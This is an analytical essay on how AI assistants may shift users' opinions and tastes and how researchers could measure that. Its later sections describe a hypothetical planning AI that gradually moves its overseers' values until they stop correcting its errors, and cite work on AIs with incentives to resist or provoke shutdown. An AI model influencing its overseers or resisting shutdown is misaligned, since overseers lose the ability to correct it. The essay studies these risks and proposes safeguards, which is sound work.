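*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that links surveys to chatbot conversations with 770 Italian adults. Each person had four conversations, one a week, in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four language models, and each person discussed either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation in all four conversations. Before each conversation, people answered questions about their personality and their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how convinced they still were of their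 initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and wrote at least 50 words about what they now thought.

All 3,080 conversations are public, so other researchers can examine what was said before someone reported a change. They can also compare the four models fairly, because people were randomly assigned to them. The 28-day ChatGPT trial by Shi and colleagues also linked logs to surveys, but it asked about preferences only on the first and last days. Four survey waves can help show whether reported changes fade or build up.

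The dataset has three weaknesses as a source on preference shifts. First, participants rated how much a conversation changed their opinion instead of stating the opinion before and after it. People may misjudge the change, and the rating doesn't record its direction. Second, there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so changes over the four weeks could come from the news or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Third, the conversations were very different from ordinary use. People had to write at least 50 words in their first message and complete ten turns, and the chatbot had hidden instructions to point out fallacies at the start and never let the user change the subject.

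Some participants may have copied their written answers from a website or a chatbot. In the sample answer that Carrillo and colleagues print, a participant asked what they now think about climate change gives a textbook definition followed by a formatted list of causes. Anyone who uses these answers to measure opinions should check how many look copied.

A stronger study would measure people's opinions directly at every wave, during ordinary use. The order of events would provide some evidence about cause. If one-sided answers in March predicted a change in the resident's opinion in April, the assistant might have influenced her. If her opinion changed first and the answers followed, the assistant was more likely reflecting her view. Something else, such as a new job with the developer, could still have caused both, so the researchers would ideally also randomly vary how strongly the assistant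 agreed with people.

### Who can obtain the data

Outside researchers could not have repeated the Claude study, because only Anthropic has the conversations. Sharma and colleagues published summaries instead of transcripts, along with their classification instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis. The European Union's Digital Services Act may help outside researchers get such data, because it requires online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying risks to society.

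*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under this law, the first time it had done so for a chatbot. The obligations start in January 2027, so as of December 2026 researchers can't use the law to obtain ChatGPT data.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its web search, although most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which often involves no search. They argue that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision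 as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. On that reading, researchers might obtain data on which news sites ChatGPT cites, but not on how it responds to someone who asks whether to leave their partner.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access under the law. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service, but this is of little use for studying private conversations. For other data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research institution, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The project must concern a listed risk, such as harm to elections, public debate or mental well-being, so a study of preference shifts could qualify. The regulator has 80 working days to send the company a request or explain why it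 can't, though it may take longer.

The early record is discouraging. Researchers have been able to apply for data since October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that nobody had obtained any data at that point. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on the first day and learned almost four months later that its application had failed five of the seven criteria. The Weizenbaum Institute also points out that researchers have to request specific data without knowing what a company collects. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but these don't have to be complete.

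Regulators can let researchers analyse data inside a secure system without receiving a copy, which would suit private conversations. Researchers might usefully request OpenAI's records of any experiment that randomly gave some users a different model or feature, along with counts of flattering or one-sided answers in each group. The law gives access only to existing data, so a request wouldn't help if OpenAI had never run such an experiment.

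Researchers who don't want to wait can ask volunteers to share their chat histories and answer regular surveys. They would then know what each person read and what they believed at several points in time. But people may refuse to take part, or may first delete their most private conversations, such as those about relationships and health, where Sharma and colleagues found some of the highest rates of potential distortion.

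## Shifts in whole populations that comparisons between users miss

A trial that compares people who have a system with people who don't works well if the system affects only its users. But the system can also influence the comparison group indirectly, and this spillover makes the two groups more alike. If the system influences both groups equally, the trial will find no difference, however much their preferences have shifted.

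### Influence that reaches the control group

The best-known measurement of spillover comes from an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections, which randomly varied whether Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote. By Bak-Coleman and colleagues' account, the message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it. The direct effect was less than a fifth of the total.

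*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2012 repeat of the experiment. Assigning someone to the messages raised their probability of voting by 0.24 percentage points. Each close friend assigned to the main message, a banner at the top of the feed, raised it by another 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends. A comparison between users misses this effect of friends because the experiment assigned 98% of users to the banner, so nearly all the friends of people in the control group had it too.

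| | Effect of own messages | Effect of friends' banners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated users | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Control users | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Difference | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Treated users became 0.73 percentage points more likely to vote than they would have been if nobody had seen the messages. Comparing them with untreated users shows only the direct effect, estimated at a third of that increase. The fraction is uncertain because the direct effect could have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.44 points.

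The 2020 experiments on Facebook had a similar problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and shared. This spillover made the two groups more alike and probably pushed the estimated effects towards zero. Spillover can also make an effect look too large, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect underestimates to be more common on social media.

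In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) compares a person who quits social media alone to someone who stops smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. Friends still show the quitter posts, and news outlets still favour stories that spread well online. The quitter may also lose company if everyone else makes plans on an app. Small effects in trials of individuals are therefore compatible with either large or small effects from mass adoption. Felton's argument weakens those trchial results as evidence against social media harms, but it doesn't show that the harms exist.

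### What trials of individuals can still show

These trials can still be useful despite spillover. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) proved in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* that the usual comparison is likely to be close to an average treatment effect if the trial is large and spillover is limited or moderate, although the usual confidence intervals may be wrong. As Felton notes, however, this average treatment effect is the effect of changing one person's treatment while most other people carry on as before.

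That helps a resident decide whether to give up her assistant while her neighbours keep theirs, but it doesn't tell a government what the town would think if nobody had an assistant. In the voting example, the individual would need the 0.24-point figure and the government would need the 0.73-point figure.

Even if an estimate is biased towards zero, the true effect may not be large. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the Facebook experiments could detect only a small fraction of social media's cumulative effect. But it concludes from other evidence that social media has probably not contributed hugely to polarisation in the United States.

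Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising groups of people who influence one another. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a method that assigns clusters of connected users to the same version of Kuaishou, a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The method substantially reduced spillover compared with assigning users one by one. Felton suggests that such trials could also measure the effects of widespread access to generative AI.

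Such trials need more people, because people in the same town or school tend to resemble each other and each additional person provides less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people measured in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With 100 people per town and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 3. A trial that needed 4,900 people per group to detect a shift of 0.034 SD would then need about 14,600, from 146 towns in each group.

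### When individuals and the population move in opposite directions

Sometimes the collective effect differs from the effect on individuals in direction as well as size. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, one group saw ten podcasts chosen mainly from their music history. The other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

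Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9%. With them, the average listener's streams were 11.5% less varied by category, but the differences between listeners were 6.0% greater. The figure for individual listeners is less certain because it includes only those who streamed at least one podcast. Personalisation attracted people who would otherwise have streamed none, so the listeners with and without it were not strictly comparable.

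The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose four people each listen to a different show, and a recommender then leads all four to listen to the same two. Each person now listens to two shows instead of one, but the group as a whole listens to two instead of four. Holtz and colleagues cite another field experiment in which recommendations reduced variety across users without reducing it for individuals.

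None of this shows that tastes changed. In another version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues report that the effects faded quickly once the personalised recommendations stopped. People seem to have listened to what Spotify offered and then returned to their earlier habits.

A simulation published in October 2026 suggests that a debate can also reorganise while individual attitudes stay the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* models which posts Italian Twitter users saw from politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, and which ones they retweeted. It measures segregation by looking for clusters of accounts that share an audience with each other but not with other accounts. Switching every user to a chronological feed lowered this measure in every simulated run, by 0.11 on average. Switching only 10% of users lowered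 it in 86% of runs.

Earlier field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X found that the same switch did not detectably change polarisation. Both results can be true, because people can spread their attention across more sources without changing their minds. However, the simulated users have no attitudes, and they see only accounts they retweeted the month before, so the fall in segregation comes entirely from how they divide their attention among those accounts. The field experiments took place in the United States, and nobody has yet observed both results in the same population.

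### Why assistants leave no untouched group

Spillover between users may at first be weaker for assistants than for social media, because conversations are private. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) provides some support for this. In its experiment, giving patients access to a health chatbot changed the tests and prescriptions they received, but differences in practice between groups of physicians disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. The physicians apparently hadn't picked up new habits from patients who used the chatbot, though more such patients might have had a greater effect.

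But some of the text that assistants write in private conversations becomes public. When the resident sends her assistant's comment to the consultation, it reaches councillors and neighbours who never asked an assistant about the forest.

More than a billion people use language models, and a few companies supply most of these models. If a popular model slightly favours economic arguments, it may do so for nearly everyone who asks. Most people in a control group will already use some assistant too. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, asked participants how often they used AI and repeated its analyses taking their answers into account. The main results held, which supports the comparison between the study's groups but can't show how AI use had already affected all of them.

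Let b be the change in opinion that would have happened anyway, c the shift that assistants in general have caused, and d the effect of the feature under test. Then

change in the treated group = b + c + d

change in the control group = b + c

difference = d

Suppose a company gives half of its users a memory feature for a year and asks all of them whether economic need should come before conservation. The numbers below are invented.

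| | Agree at the start | Agree after a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with memory | 50.0% | 56.2% | +6.2 |
| Users without memory | 50.0% | 56.0% | +6.0 |
| The same people in a world without assistants | 50.0% | 51.0% | +1.0 |

The difference between the groups is 0.2 points, so the company can truthfully report that memory has almost no effect. Yet assistants have moved both groups by about 5 points. Testing more users would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2-point difference. The change in the control group is some evidence of this larger shift, but it includes the 1 point that would have happened anyway. The company can't subtract that point because nobody can observe the last row of the table.

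### Convergence in writing and speech

The best evidence for a common shift so far concerns style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, reviews earlier experiments. In one, using a language model made different people's essays more alike. In another, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar. Writing also converges when people use models from different companies, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), so competition between providers may do little to preserve variety.

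It is less clear that people's ideas are converging. The same review describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made style more uniform and less complex but left the core content unchanged. Many studies measure how similar texts are by converting them into lists of numbers and comparing the lists, but *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that this score responds first to length. If assistants change how much people write, the score could change even if people's ideas remain just as varied.

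Written text also can't show whether people have adopted a model's style or pasted its words. For this reason, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) and *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) both use unscripted podcasts. Yakura and colleagues, who have since extended their data to April 2026, identified words that GPT models add when editing human text, then tracked those words in 824,634 podcast episodes.

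Yakura and colleagues estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT. They combined the frequencies of other words that the models neither favour nor avoid, weighted to match the word's own frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates.

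But the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to about 15% below the estimate. By then people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Other words that AI models favour, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common. A shift across a whole population can reverse once people notice it, and a study that compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise in "delve".

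Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot can cause such changes. In a picture-guessing game with 496 people, the chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed the pattern. The experiment was a single session, so it shows how the change could begin but not how long the change lasts.

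A model can change people's vocabulary without changing their opinions, or the reverse, so researchers should not use style as a measure of belief. Counting favoured words would not detect the shift in moral judgments in the experiment by Teng and colleagues. But style matters in itself if people come to like it. When participants in the picture game chose the better label for an object, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, which suggests a slight change in taste.

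### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way beliefs could converge too. A model learns from what people write, and its answers pass that on to other people. Those people become more confident in these beliefs and write more of the same, which later models learn from. Lock-in is the state in which one set of beliefs dominates and new evidence can hardly dislodge it.

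In their mathematical model, N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. Each regularly gets new evidence of their own and also consults one AI, which pools everyone's beliefs. The problem is double counting. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, the group fails to settle on the truth when

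(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by the amount on the left. If that amount is above 1, the recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence accumulates, and early errors become permanent. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

Lock-in may not be inevitable, even with a hundred million users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge counteract the loop. The model also assumes that people never realise they are hearing their own views repeated.

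Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four contested topics. Opinions converged near one extreme on every topic. But the same small language model played both the people and the authority, with instructions about how much the people should trust the authority, so the result may reflect how that model behaves.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations between people and GPT models, held through a public website over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, the results for all six measures of variety pointed downwards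 after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

The evidence is preliminary. Something else may have changed around the time of the updates, and the messages show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. For example, people might raise fewer political subjects because they have started using the chatbot for work.

Measuring only how varied opinions are can also miss a common shift. Suppose five residents rate their support for the development at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 out of 100. If an assistant raises every rating by 5 points, the spread doesn't change. If it moves every rating halfway towards 50, the spread halves but the average stays at 50. Researchers therefore need to track both the average and the spread.

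### Designs that can detect a common shift

A sudden outage lets researchers compare life with and without an assistant, and its timing usually has nothing to do with users' opinions. But like other withdrawal trials, outages tend to be short, so they are better for studying how well people work without help than for measuring beliefs.

A staggered launch by region or language is more informative. If opinion moves by 6 points where an assistant is available and by 1 point where people are still waiting, the 5-point difference estimates the common shift that the memory trial missed. This works only if the waiting regions have no similar assistant and if both groups would have followed the same trend without the launch. Few places still lack a similar assistant, and the order of launches is rarely random. Launching by language reduces spillover, but news and social media posts still cross language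 borders. With so few regions or languages to compare, one election or recession could distort the result, even if each has millions of users.

Researchers can also randomly assign people to models with different leanings, so nobody has to go without an assistant. If one model moves people 4 points towards the development and another moves them 1 point, the trial will show a difference of 3 points but miss the 1 point that both models cause. The convergence in writing across companies' models suggests that such shared influence could be large. Adding a group whose assistant is deliberately given a different leaning would reveal more of it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could do this with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

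Long-running surveys are probably the best way to look for shifts that have already happened, because some have asked the same questions since well before 2022. Comparing answers from before and after ChatGPT's release would give weak evidence, because much else has happened since then. The podcast study suggests a better method. Researchers could ask the most widely used assistants the survey's questions many times and record which way the answers lean. They could then test whether public opinion has moved furthest from its earlier trend on the questions where the assistants lean most strongly, and whether it has moved in the same direction. A war or a recession could also shift some answers, but those shifts are less likely to match the assistants' leanings across hundreds of questions.

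Assistants may also lean towards views that were already becoming more popular, because they learn from what people write. Repeating the analysis with invented launch dates, as Yakura and colleagues did, would help detect this. If opinion was already moving towards the assistants' answers before the assistants existed, they did not start the shift.

Surveys usually have far fewer questions than the 3,535 words that Yakura and colleagues analysed, so this method would probably miss small shifts. Questions added now can provide a baseline for future assistants, though not one from before ChatGPT. The most useful questions to add would be about subjects that people often discuss with assistants, such as relationships, health and work.

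## What an unnoticed shift would do to safety by human correction

Human correction can keep an imperfect AI safe as long as people still recognise its errors. If using the AI gradually changes what people count as an error, correction could fail without anyone breaking a rule or ignoring a warning.

### How an error could come to look smaller

Suppose the council near the forest uses an AI to recommend which building projects to approve. The resident joins a panel that reviews the recommendations every month and can order the council to retrain or withdraw the AI. The argument has four steps.

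1. The AI's values are slightly wrong. It gives wildlife less weight than the panel would.
2. The council relies on the panel to notice this and correct it.
3. Panel members also use the AI to summarise applications and draft their opinions. Month by month, their own sense of how much wildlife matters moves towards the AI's.
4. The recommendations now look closer to correct, although the AI hasn't changed. The panel objects less and eventually stops objecting.

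The third step is the most doubtful because it requires the AI to change the panel's values in the direction of its own error. A shift in some other direction would not hide the error and might expose it. But the AI would not have to plan the shift, which could be a by-product of ordinary use.

### What corrigibility leaves open

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

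Soares and colleagues studied the simple case of an AI with a shutdown button. An AI that expects a higher score from running than from shutting down has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button, while one that expects the reverse has an incentive to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but it doesn't prevent accidental influence. The planning AI could obey the ban on trying to manipulate people and still change the panel's standards through its summaries.

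A second approach starts from Russell's idea that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's decision. Suppose the planning AI gives a recommendation a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the town and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI waits, and the panel allows every good recommendation and stops every bad one, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

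If the panel lets through a fraction q of the bad recommendations, waiting is worth 6 − 4q. A panel that approves everything (q = 1) reduces the value to 2, the same as if the AI had never asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the incentive to defer depends on how well people choose what they prefer. Their counterexample is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not be able to turn the car off. Their game keeps the person's preferences fixed, so it can't represent someone whose preferences the machine changes.

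*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes earlier work showing that, when people choose imperfectly, an AI that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. But an AI with slightly wrong values is badly placed to decide what the panel really wants.

Carey and Everitt (2023) proved in *Human Control* that an AI does a person no harm on average if it shuts down when told to, if shutting it down does no harm on average, and if it keeps the person "vigilant". A vigilant person orders a shutdown whenever, on the information available, continuing would be worse than stopping. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also assumes vigilance in its proof that a corrigible AI benefits people.

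The proof is less reassuring if the panel's standards can shift. If "worse" means worse by the panel's original values, a panel whose standards have shifted is no longer vigilant, and the guarantee no longer applies. If it means worse by the panel's current values, the panel can be vigilant and still approve projects it would once have stopped. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions allow an AI to influence people's moods and preferences, as long as it does enough good for them to want it to continue.

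They also focus on a single shutdown decision, whereas a gradual shift happens over many interactions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses the problem for people who are imperfectly rational, but leaves repeated interaction as an open question.

### How fast the standards would have to move

A simple model shows what the argument needs. Suppose that the gap between the AI's values and the panel's starts at 10, and the panel acts only if it sees a gap above 6. Each month, the panel's standards close a fraction k of the remaining gap. After t months, the panel sees a gap of

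10 × (1 − k)ᵗ

These numbers are invented, and the AI stays the same throughout.

| Month | Perceived gap if standards close 5% a month | Perceived gap if they close 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 5.4 | 8.9 |

If the gap between the panel's standards and the AI's shrinks by 5% a month, it falls below 6 points after about ten months, and nobody objects any more. Suppose that in month twelve the AI recommends building on the only breeding site of an endangered species. The panel should withdraw the AI, which is 10 points out by the panel's original standards, but by its current standards the gap is only 5.4, so it lets the recommendation through. If the gap shrinks by 1% a month, it is still 8.9 in month twelve, and the panel steps in. At that rate, the gap would take more than four years to fall below 6.

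The conclusion therefore depends on how fast the panel's standards shift and how large the error is. With these numbers, the panel misses the harm in month twelve only if the shift closes at least about 4.2% of the remaining gap each month. At 5% a month, an initial gap of 20 would stay above 6 for nearly two years, so under a gradual shift the panel would stop noticing modest errors much sooner than large ones.

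The model also leaves out everything else that influences the panel. Suppose that friends, newspapers and walks in the forest pull members back towards their original standards, undoing a fraction m of the accumulated shift each month. The perceived gap then settles at

10 × m / (k + m)

If k is 5% and m is at least 7.5%, the gap never falls below 6. A panel whose members are influenced strongly enough by their lives outside the AI would therefore keep objecting indefinitely.

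Measured effects give only a rough estimate of k, because nobody knows how far the system's position was from people's own. If the gap was 1 SD, X's algorithm closed it at about 8% a month, and the chatbot in the eight-week trial of quiet persuasion at about 2%. If the gap was 2 SD, the rates were about 4% and 1%. These rates fall on both sides of the 4.2% a month that the argument requires, so they don't show whether the argument holds.

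The rates are also rough estimates, and the true rate for the eight-week trial could be zero. The model assumes that the same fraction of the gap closes every month, which the experiments did not test. The results on X suggest that the shift may level off instead. If the panel's standards could move only 3 points in total, the perceived gap would never fall below 7 and the panel would always object.

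### Why correction might not recover

Replacing the AI does not restore the panel's judgment if the shift outlasts its cause. Switching off X's algorithm for seven weeks did not detectably reverse its effect on opinions. Suppose the planning panel's standards also stay where the AI left them. After 18 months at 5%, they have moved 6.03 points, so the panel sees a gap of only 3.97 between its standards and the faulty AI's. If the council then installed a corrected version that matched the panel's original values, the panel would see a gap of 6.03, reject that version and keep the faulty one.

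Asking people again may not help either. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe "reward lock-in", which can happen when developers train an AI to pursue what someone wanted at one time. If the AI then keeps the person's preferences from changing, periodic retraining may only confirm them. Similarly, a council that retrained its AI every year on the panel's latest judgments could train the shift into each new version.

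Approval is a poor warning sign because the panel would become more satisfied as its standards shifted. In Claude's logs, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or values. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies and helps to train assistants. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgment, even though the model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The program that classified the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect, but the result gives no reason to expect ordinary training to remove the problem.

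### The link with gradual disempowerment

The same failure could affect much larger institutions than a planning panel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. For now, people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with their interests through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on their work, taxes and cooperation.

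If AI replaced most of that work, people's deliberate influence could weaken too. Workers could no longer put pressure on employers by striking, and a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue. People's loss of economic influence could also spread to law and culture, because companies can use economic power to influence both.

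Most of this scenario doesn't require anyone's values to change. Citizens might see exactly what was wrong but lack the power to fix it, whereas the planning panel still has the power to act but no longer wants to. Both problems can arise when AI changes culture, which shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could change culture faster than societies learn to recognise the dangers, and that this could undermine the usual ways of changing course. They also point out that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well a social system serves people.

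Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If the people working with AI pass along work that doesn't reflect their own values, important parts of the economy and culture could move away from human values while people still appeared to be in charge.

Besides a shift in values, the scenario requires AI to keep progressing without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in its critique of such accounts. The planning panel's problem could arise with today's systems, but one panel's failure would be far less serious than the permanent loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

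### Where the argument could fail

Average effects in field trials were small. If weeks of quiet argument barely move ordinary users, 5% a month looks high for them. Reviewers may shift more, because they might read the AI's judgments on the same subject every working day, while many users seldom raise a given subject with an assistant. But reviewers also know that their job is to find fault, which could make them harder to influence.

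Disagreement among reviewers can also delay the failure, but not prevent it. Suppose the gaps that panel members see at the start follow a bell curve around 10, with a standard deviation of 2. About 98% of them initially see a gap above 6. If the gaps shrink by 5% a month, then after a year only those who started above 11.1 still do. That is about 29%, or six people on a panel of twenty. They could still stop the AI in month twelve if three objections were enough to start an inquiry, but not if a majority had to agree. By month 18, only about one person in 200 would object.

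Differences between competing models could provide another warning. If half of the panel used an AI that undervalued wildlife and the other half used one that overvalued it, their standards would move apart and the panel would probably notice the new disagreement. This doesn't work if the models share an error. Models from different companies already push writing in a similar direction, so using several of them may not give a panel independent opinions.

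Some errors also have consequences that people recognise whatever their values. If the AI underestimates flood risk and new houses flood, people can see that something went wrong even if their standards have changed. Errors about what matters are harder to catch this way. Everyone can see that the forest has gone, but a panel that now cares less about wildlife may consider the loss acceptable. Visible consequences can also come too late to reverse, as when a species has gone extinct.

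The main weakness in using these experiments to support the argument is that political opinions differ from the judgments overseers make. A reviewer often compares a particular answer with written criteria and has to give reasons, which may make their standards more stable than a survey answer about immigration. None of the persuasion or feed experiments measured whether months of reviewing an AI's work changed what reviewers considered acceptable.

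The evidence on overseers mostly concerns failures other than unnoticed preference shifts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people treated fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers assumed that an AI agent would do what its plan described, and that code that passed its tests was correct. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers may notice a problem and still fail to intervene effectively, and that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

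These findings show that human correction can fail, but they don't show that the AI has changed anyone's values. A developer who trusts a passing test still wants working code. More time and better tools could help a reviewer who takes shortcuts, but a reviewer whose standards have shifted could study every recommendation carefully and still approve the wrong ones.

### Safeguards and their weak points

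*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three levels of human oversight. People can approve each decision, monitor the system and intervene in unusual cases, or set goals and review overall performance. The last is the easiest to apply to large numbers of decisions, but it reveals harm to individuals late. The EU's AI Act includes a rule that overseers should remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output. That awareness may help a reviewer question a doubtful answer, but it helps less if the reviewer's standards have changed, because the answer no longer looks doubtful.

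The council could record the panel's standards as a reference point before anyone on it uses the AI. Members would write down their criteria and judge perhaps 200 sample applications, giving reasons. The samples are needed because people can keep the wording of their criteria but apply it differently. A rule against "serious harm to wildlife" might cover damage to a small pond one year and only damage to a whole forest the next. The record will gradually become less useful as new kinds of project appear, and if members have already used other assistants elsewhere, it can't show what they thought before that.

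Every few months, the council could mix some of these old cases into the panel's normal work without saying which they are. If the panel originally approved half of the projects and members normally reverse 15% of their judgments, 200 old cases would produce about 15 reversals in each direction. The two counts would rarely differ by more than 11 by chance, so a larger imbalance in favour of developers would suggest a shift. In the 5% model, the panel would still see a gap of 7.4 at a six-month check and be willing to act.

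Blind re-judging can miss small shifts, and panel members may recognise distinctive cases. Re-judging also can't show what caused a change. The law may have changed, or the panel may have learned something from months of reviewing. A second panel that did the same work without the AI would help separate these causes from the AI's influence.

The council could also keep some reviewers who use AI very little. Their standards should move less, though AI could still influence them through newspapers and colleagues who use it. Such people are becoming hard to find, and they may be unusually suspicious of AI and understand its mistakes less well. Giving a small group the power to overrule everyone else is also risky. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that a correctable AI can be redirected to serve private interests, so its makers need to choose carefully who may change it and how.

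Stopping rules fixed in advance don't depend on the panel still being worried when their conditions are met. For example, the council could commit to suspending the AI if it recommends building on any endangered species' breeding site, or if blind re-judging reveals a large enough shift. Such rules cover only harms that someone foresaw. A panel whose standards have moved may also see the rules as outdated and vote to remove them. Requiring outside approval or a six-month delay would make removal harder, but it would also make bad rules harder to fix.

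An AI might help by reporting its own influence. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making correctability an AI's only goal, so that it treats itself as a flawed tool and helps people find and fix its mistakes. Such an AI could tell panel members that their judgments were changing. But they would be relying on the AI to recognise an effect that researchers find hard to measure, so its reports could supplement the other checks but not replace them.

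### Whose standards should count

All these safeguards compare people's current standards with their earlier ones, but the earlier ones may have been worse. Perhaps the panel used to reject every project near a pond and has since learned that careful building does little damage. Kulveit and colleagues note that the value many Western societies now place on individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. A safety system that always restored the old standards would prevent moral progress as well as corruption.

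Carroll and colleagues review philosophers' disagreement about which of a person's changing selves should have authority. Under Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory", people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to future ones. A panel applying this theory would guard against its own later standards in month one, but follow those same standards in month twelve.

Always acting on a person's earlier preferences can be cruel. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into becoming one. Derek then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him to pursue an ambition he no longer has.

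Siding with the later self has the opposite problem. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing that judgment, and suggested requiring that people endorse the nudge both before and after it.

Carroll and colleagues extend this idea to an AI that acts over a long period. Under their rule, the AI's behaviour must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences a person could come to hold. This protects the panel's original standards without ignoring its new ones, but it is very cautious. If the possible preferences conflict enough, the rule permits the AI only to do nothing.

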